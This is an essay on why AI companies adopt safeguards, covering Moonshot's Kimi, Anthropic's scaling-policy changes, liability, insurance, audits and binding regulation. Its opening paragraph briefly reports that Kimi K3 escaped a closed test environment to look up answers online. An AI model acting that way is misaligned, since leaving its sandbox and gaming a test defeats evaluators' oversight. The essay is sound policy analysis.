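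Moonshot may have been thinking of governments as well as customers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. In July the White House accused the company of using banned American chips. In August Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a closed test environment to look up the answers online. Both events gave Moonshot a reason to appear responsible, though neither proves why it curbed the new model's hacking ability.

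### Anthropic drops a promise to pause, then delays

Slowing down to make a model safer hurts a company more than filtering its training data does, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out the protections its models would need at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put these protections in place before its models reached the next level.

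Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as improving transparency and accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports, outside reviewers, and safety recommendations for the whole industry.

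Under the old promise, development was supposed to stop by default at a set point unless the protections were ready. Under the new policy, Anthropic's leaders have to decide to slow down, when competition may make that expensive. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. A promise that customers, governments and rivals can't rely on does little to persuade other companies to hold back too.

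Nine months later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

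Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half its lead. Anthropic was willing to accept the delay without any legal duty to do so, which is evidence that voluntary safeguards can go beyond what customers pay for. However, theft of a model would also hurt Anthropic, so the company gets part of the benefit.

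The effect on outsiders' safety may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland wants, Lifland favours an early pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

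Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also called for industry-wide rules. A company that already bears the cost of a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too. Europe's payment rules put the same cost on competing shops. AI regulation is harder to apply to a whole market because customers and attackers can also use models from other countries.

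### Voluntary frameworks across the industry

Anthropic is one of many companies with such a policy. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks mostly describe what a company will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta promised not to release a model it rated as high risk, while Microsoft required more review and protections.

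These frameworks have affected what companies do. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help beginners develop weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. Customers probably didn't demand these safeguards, since most have no interest in weapons and would notice the safeguards only when a filter blocked a harmless request.

But outsiders can't easily tell how well companies follow their own rules, because there are no standard external audits and companies publish little of the necessary information. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven compliance. The frameworks also focus more on weapons, hacking and loss of control than on harms that already have victims, such as unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images.

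### Do voluntary safeguards keep regulation away?

Yew and Judge argue that companies also use protective technology to limit what governments require of them. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that software can reduce the cost of complying with the law. Software can help a company avoid an existing rule, and Yew and Judge add that it can also influence what future rules require.

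A company might use encryption to avoid a rule. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted data so that Google could learn whether people who saw an advert later bought the product in a shop. Google argued that the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personally identifiable data, and many privacy laws apply only to such data. End-to-end encryption can also save a messaging company the trouble of answering official demands for people's messages. Users still get real protection, but the company has another reason to provide it.

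For AI safety, Yew and Judge worry more about companies' influence on future laws. Companies describe their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But when California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic cited the immaturity of such tests as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI companies also fund outside research on testing, which makes the field look more authoritative, while the need for further research remains a reason to delay legislation. Yew and Judge compare this to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own bonds.

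Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that such software is important to innovation, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. Companies also emphasise that AI can now help train and supervise other AI. Yew and Judge worry that this could make it harder to decide which people are responsible when something goes wrong.

The two positions on testing can be consistent, because a company can change its own rules as soon as a test turns out to be flawed, while changing a law may take years. More generally, acting early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma." The argument for waiting is still suspect when it comes from companies that hold much of the missing evidence and choose what to publish.

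GovAI replies differently, arguing that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This counts against the claim that they keep regulation away altogether, but it fits Yew and Judge's broader concern that companies influence what the rules contain. California's law, for example, requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. These requirements are easier for companies to accept than a fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be, though they may also be a sensible first step while testing is unreliable.

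Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people, and a safeguard can work well even if a company adopted it to please lawmakers. The prospect of regulation may be one of the stronger reasons to protect outsiders, since customers give companies so little reason to do so. But a company could drop a safeguard once regulation seems less likely, as long as no law requires it.

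## Liability, insurance and audits as substitutes for mandates

Liability gives a company a more lasting reason to protect outsiders than the prospect of regulation does, because a court can make the company pay for the harm it causes. If the company buys insurance against such claims, the insurer also has a reason to demand safeguards. Lawmakers could then get safeguards without deciding which ones companies need. American payment cards and cyber insurance have both tested parts of this idea. Liability spread chip cards quickly but didn't reliably reduce fraud, and cyber insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones.

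### How a premium could pay for a safeguard

Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and a safeguard costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year, so it is worth having. A company liable for all the harm would save money on average by buying the safeguard, while one that never pays for the harm would just be out $400,000 a year.

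Insurance can weaken or preserve the incentive that liability gives companies to adopt a safeguard. If an insurer charges every company of a given size $1 million a year, a company pays the same premium with or without the safeguard. Economists call the resulting loss of care moral hazard. The incentive returns if the insurer takes $500,000 off the premium for companies with the safeguard, or refuses to cover those without it. But the insurer has to know that the safeguard works and that the company uses it.

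All of this depends on the company being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the state's advisers that without liability, insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of harm.

### Chip cards spread, but fraud didn't always fall

Older American payment cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy. A chip creates a different code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. In many countries governments pushed banks and shops to adopt chips. In the United States the card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, pushed them to switch by changing the rules on who pays for fraud.

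From October 1, 2015, a shop became liable for certain fraud if the customer's bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank still paid if both of them had adopted chips, or if neither had. The rule did not apply to petrol stations until October 2020. According to the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, purchases made with a chip card at a chip terminal were under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015. By 2022, the share had reached nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, but only 60% for prepaid cards.

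Adoption was therefore fast, but the effect on fraud in shops depended on the network:

| Debit card fraud in shops, cents per $100 spent | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit cards, networks that traditionally ask for a PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards, networks that traditionally ask for a PIN | 1.1 | about 1.6 |

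The early results looked better. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports the company's figure of a 54% drop in counterfeit fraud costs at shops that had finished or nearly finished switching to EMV. Criminals could still use fake cards at other shops, so this doesn't show that fraud fell overall. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the counterfeit fraud rate dropped to 6.6 cents in 2017 but had climbed back by 2021.

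One likely reason is that the new cards kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may read the stripe instead. The bank generally pays for that kind of fraud, so a shop with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the card. Stolen cards were also easy to use, because these networks didn't require a PIN and in 2018 stopped asking for a signature. France and Australia, which used chips with PINs, had far less of both kinds of fraud. The American rule rewarded shops for installing chip terminals but didn't reward anyone for closing these other gaps.

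Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the rule took effect, and expected the increase to fade as more merchants adopted chips. But in 2021, merchants on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks lost 7.9 cents to fraud per $100 of in-person debit spending, compared with 4.3 cents for banks. Cardholders' losses had also risen, to 2.5 cents, for reasons the Kansas City Fed couldn't establish.

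*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge in online fraud after the country switched to chip cards, although people often say that chips simply push fraud online, as happened in several other countries. On the larger networks, the online fraud rate for debit cards rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the change, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. Hayashi suggests that criminals had little need to move online while fraud in shops was still easy, and that American companies already had better online defences than companies in other countries had when those countries switched.

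Online losses did grow, because people spent much more online. Online debit spending on the larger networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, while merchants' loss rate rose from 10 to 13.4 cents per $100. If those rates applied to all that spending, merchants' annual losses rose from about $360 million to $2.4 billion.

Liability was much less effective at spreading protection online. American merchants usually pay for online fraud, but the bank pays if the customer has passed an extra check called 3D Secure. This gives merchants a financial reason to use the check, yet few do compared with merchants in Europe, where the law requires a second factor for many payments. This is probably because a shop acting alone can lose more from abandoned purchases than it saves in fraud. Chip terminals also cost money, but they don't drive many customers away.

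### What cyber insurers learned

The card networks knew which device they wanted shops to install, whereas the government hoped that cyber insurers would find out which defences worked. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, traces the cyber insurance market to a 2002 California law that made companies report thefts of personal data. Victims who learned of a theft could sue, so companies bought insurance against the cost. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The idea was that insurers would see which defences prevented claims and reward customers who used them, much as fire insurers reward customers who install sprinklers. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, far faster than a legislature could change the law.

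The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers ended up setting premiums based on a company's revenue and industry. To find out more, they would have had to inspect large, complicated computer systems, so they mostly sent questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses two-factor authentication even if it has forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

Insurers also learned less from past claims than the government had hoped. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods once defences improved. Some insurers avoided collecting details of an incident because the victims' lawyers might obtain them. Around 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers and led them to raise premiums sharply.

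Insurers still managed to price risk across the market as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that their loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion. The ratio jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then returned to its earlier level. But as Trout acknowledges, an insurer can price its total risk correctly while charging careful and careless customers the same.

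Some insurers required customers to use a second login factor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make it standard, while Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers struggled even to identify the most important defences. Neither article measures whether the requirement reduced losses. The recovery in loss ratios doesn't show that it did, because insurers had also raised their prices. If claims stay at $70 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $140 million, the loss ratio drops from 70% to 50% even if the second factor prevents no attacks. A better test would compare claims from similar companies that adopted the second factor at different times because their insurers set different deadlines.

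### Losses too large for a company to pay

Liability and voluntary insurance both weaken when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose the AI company in the earlier example has only $20 million. It loses at most $20 million in a disaster, so halving a 1% risk saves it $100,000 a year on average. The safeguard still prevents $500,000 of harm for $400,000, but the company has no financial reason to buy it.

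A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause also has little reason to buy full insurance. A fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $200,000. Most of the premium would protect victims whom the company could never have repaid. A legal duty to insure changes this by making the company pay now for damages it could otherwise avoid through bankruptcy. Trout cites research on environmental damage that found compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

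Trout then asks which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, but many start-ups plausibly couldn't. Trout was surprised that limited assets weren't the main problem for the largest developers. But even they plausibly couldn't survive liability for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

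### AI policies and exclusions in 2026

Most ordinary business policies don't mention AI, and brokers have generally expected them to cover familiar problems such as false answers and copyright claims. Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI-related damage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to add such exclusions to corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026, and many of the exclusions could take effect as companies renew their policies.

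A small specialist market is moving in the other direction. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening AI tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks applicants how they manage their AI before covering them. These insurers are doing what proponents of insurance as a substitute for mandates hope for, but their policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

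The largest developers need far more insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one set of copyright claims. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These are among the disasters that worry AI researchers most.

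CSIS fears that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. It wants a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate risks, and preparations for government support in case losses are too large for insurers. Its worst case, in which insurers' exclusions halt AI adoption, seems unlikely while companies can still choose to carry the risk themselves. CSIS gives less weight to a safety advantage of exclusions, which is that a solvent company without insurance pays for its own accidents and so keeps the full incentive to prevent them. But an insurer that withdraws without explanation doesn't tell its customers which protections would restore their cover.

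### Could insurers regulate AI developers?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. Insurers have few records of AI accidents, the technology changes quickly, and most insurers lack the expertise to assess a company's models. They will therefore set premiums by crude measures such as size and industry, so a company won't lower its premium by spending on safety. A fault in one widely used model could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once, so insurers will limit what they cover. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change how companies protect their models.

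Trout accepts much of this but argues that even a crude premium that rises with a company's sales makes a risky business more expensive to expand. Trout adds that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain defences, such as those against prompt injection, instead of adjusting the price. Insurers would then not need to work out how much each defence is worth, though they would still have to check that it was in place.

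Trout mainly asks when insurance reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. The insurer must first have a problem to correct, and it can add little where customers already punish companies for small, frequent product faults. It can do more about rare disasters that harm outsiders. AI companies may do too little to prevent these because they are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and safety research by one company also benefits its rivals. An insurer that covered them all could pay for that research and recover the cost through fewer claims. American car insurers did something similar when they funded the institute whose crash tests influence how manufacturers design cars.

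The insurer must then be willing and able to help prevent losses. Trout finds that specialists do this better than general insurers, and that mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record. Competition can discourage an insurer from investing in prevention, because a rival can offer the newly safer customer a lower price. Clear and strict liability helps, because if companies are liable only when they fall below industry standards, an insurer may prefer to keep those standards low or to spend its money on lawyers.

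Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects reactors and charges higher premiums for those that do badly. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

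Trout therefore proposes that the few leading AI developers should each have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned, since the developer would still bear the risk. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much more than $500 million of such cover, so governments should encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. By contrast, a requirement for many companies to carry about $100 million of general AI cover would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, wait for claims, and exclude the disasters that matter most if the law let them.

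This plan leaves the choice of safeguards to the insurer, but it still needs a law. The nuclear comparison favors the plan, because AI models change within months, while a reactor runs for decades. Insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't imagined. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. A policy capped at $2 billion would also give an insurer no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $5 billion or $500 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would probably gain business from a mandate, though it didn't fund the research.

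AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors, not just insurers, through catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are meant to push developers to adopt tougher safety standards, but investors, like insurers, would find it hard to judge which developers are safe.

### Audits and disclosures

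Customers, insurers and investors could reward safer companies if they could identify them. Buyers in Akerlof's used-car market faced the same difficulty, because they couldn't tell good cars from bad ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information alone can't solve this, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders often need an expert to interpret the rest. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential material, check developers' safety claims, and assess their practices against recognised standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including the models that only its staff use and its protection against theft.

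Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all leading models. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception. An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

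The other difficulty is who hires the auditor. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) sees a conflict of interest in letting developers choose. Anderson saw a similar conflict when vendors shopped around for lenient evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and new ways of paying auditors. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong. That is an advantage, but cyber insurers also had money at stake and still relied on questionnaires.

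Even an accurate audit mostly helps people who can act on it, such as customers who can switch to another model. To protect people who don't use the model but could be harmed by it, an audit has to reach someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator, a court or a large buyer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, which would influence any developer that wants their business.

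| Measure | What it does if voluntary | What a law can add |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Tells customers, investors and insurers what the auditor found | A duty to admit auditors and fix the problems they find |
| Disclosure | Shows what the company chooses to publish | A common format, deadlines, and penalties for leaving things out |
| Insurance | Covers losses the company expects to have to pay | A duty to cover losses the company could escape through bankruptcy |

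Liability isn't in the table because it already depends on law, or on a contract as strong as the card networks'. Lawmakers have recently been more willing to require disclosure than to expand liability. California replaced a vetoed bill focused on liability with a law focused on transparency, according to an article for the Institute for Law & AI. The European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability.

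Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes making audits and disclosures legal requirements in the United States. The government would examine leading developers itself and accredit private verifiers. In the final phase, it would assign a verifier for each type of risk, which largely answers Weil's objection. Developers would report every quarter, and after any important change, on how far AI has automated their research. The government would keep filings confidential and publish only a yearly summary, so customers would have little new information for comparing companies, and the plan would rely mainly on officials to act.

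### Why other industries adopted binding rules

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, looked at how American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care came to have common security rules. The bodies behind those rules had concluded that market forces wouldn't produce enough protection. RAND identifies three more specific reasons:

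- One careless company could endanger others that depended on it, as in the electricity grid.
- A failure could be catastrophic for outsiders, as at a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor.
- Companies held sensitive information about patients or the government.

All three could apply to AI developers, but the second is closest to the harms that customers and insurers neglect. Some of the rules aren't compulsory for everyone. Companies can avoid the security rules attached to certain government contracts by not taking those contracts, and the payment industry wrote and enforces its own standard for protecting card data.

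The electricity industry tried voluntary rules first. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States, power companies set up an organisation to promote reliability. It couldn't force its members to follow its standards, and some didn't. The organisation asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The voluntary period still helped, because the government could approve and enforce standards that the industry had already developed.

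RAND chose industries that already had security rules, so its study can't show how often markets managed without them. RAND also had too little public data to determine which approach produced the best security. The study focuses on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, which developers have some reason to do anyway. RAND sets out four options for AI: compulsory standards, conditions for selling to the government, industry-run certification, and voluntary cooperation. It expects compulsory standards to provide the most security and cost companies the most, and suggests that policymakers choose based on how dangerous they think AI could become.

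Binding rules also need people with the legal authority to enforce them. The office that enforces American health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while reports of stolen health data rose sharply. The government could no longer enforce security rules for chemical plants after the law behind them expired in 2023.
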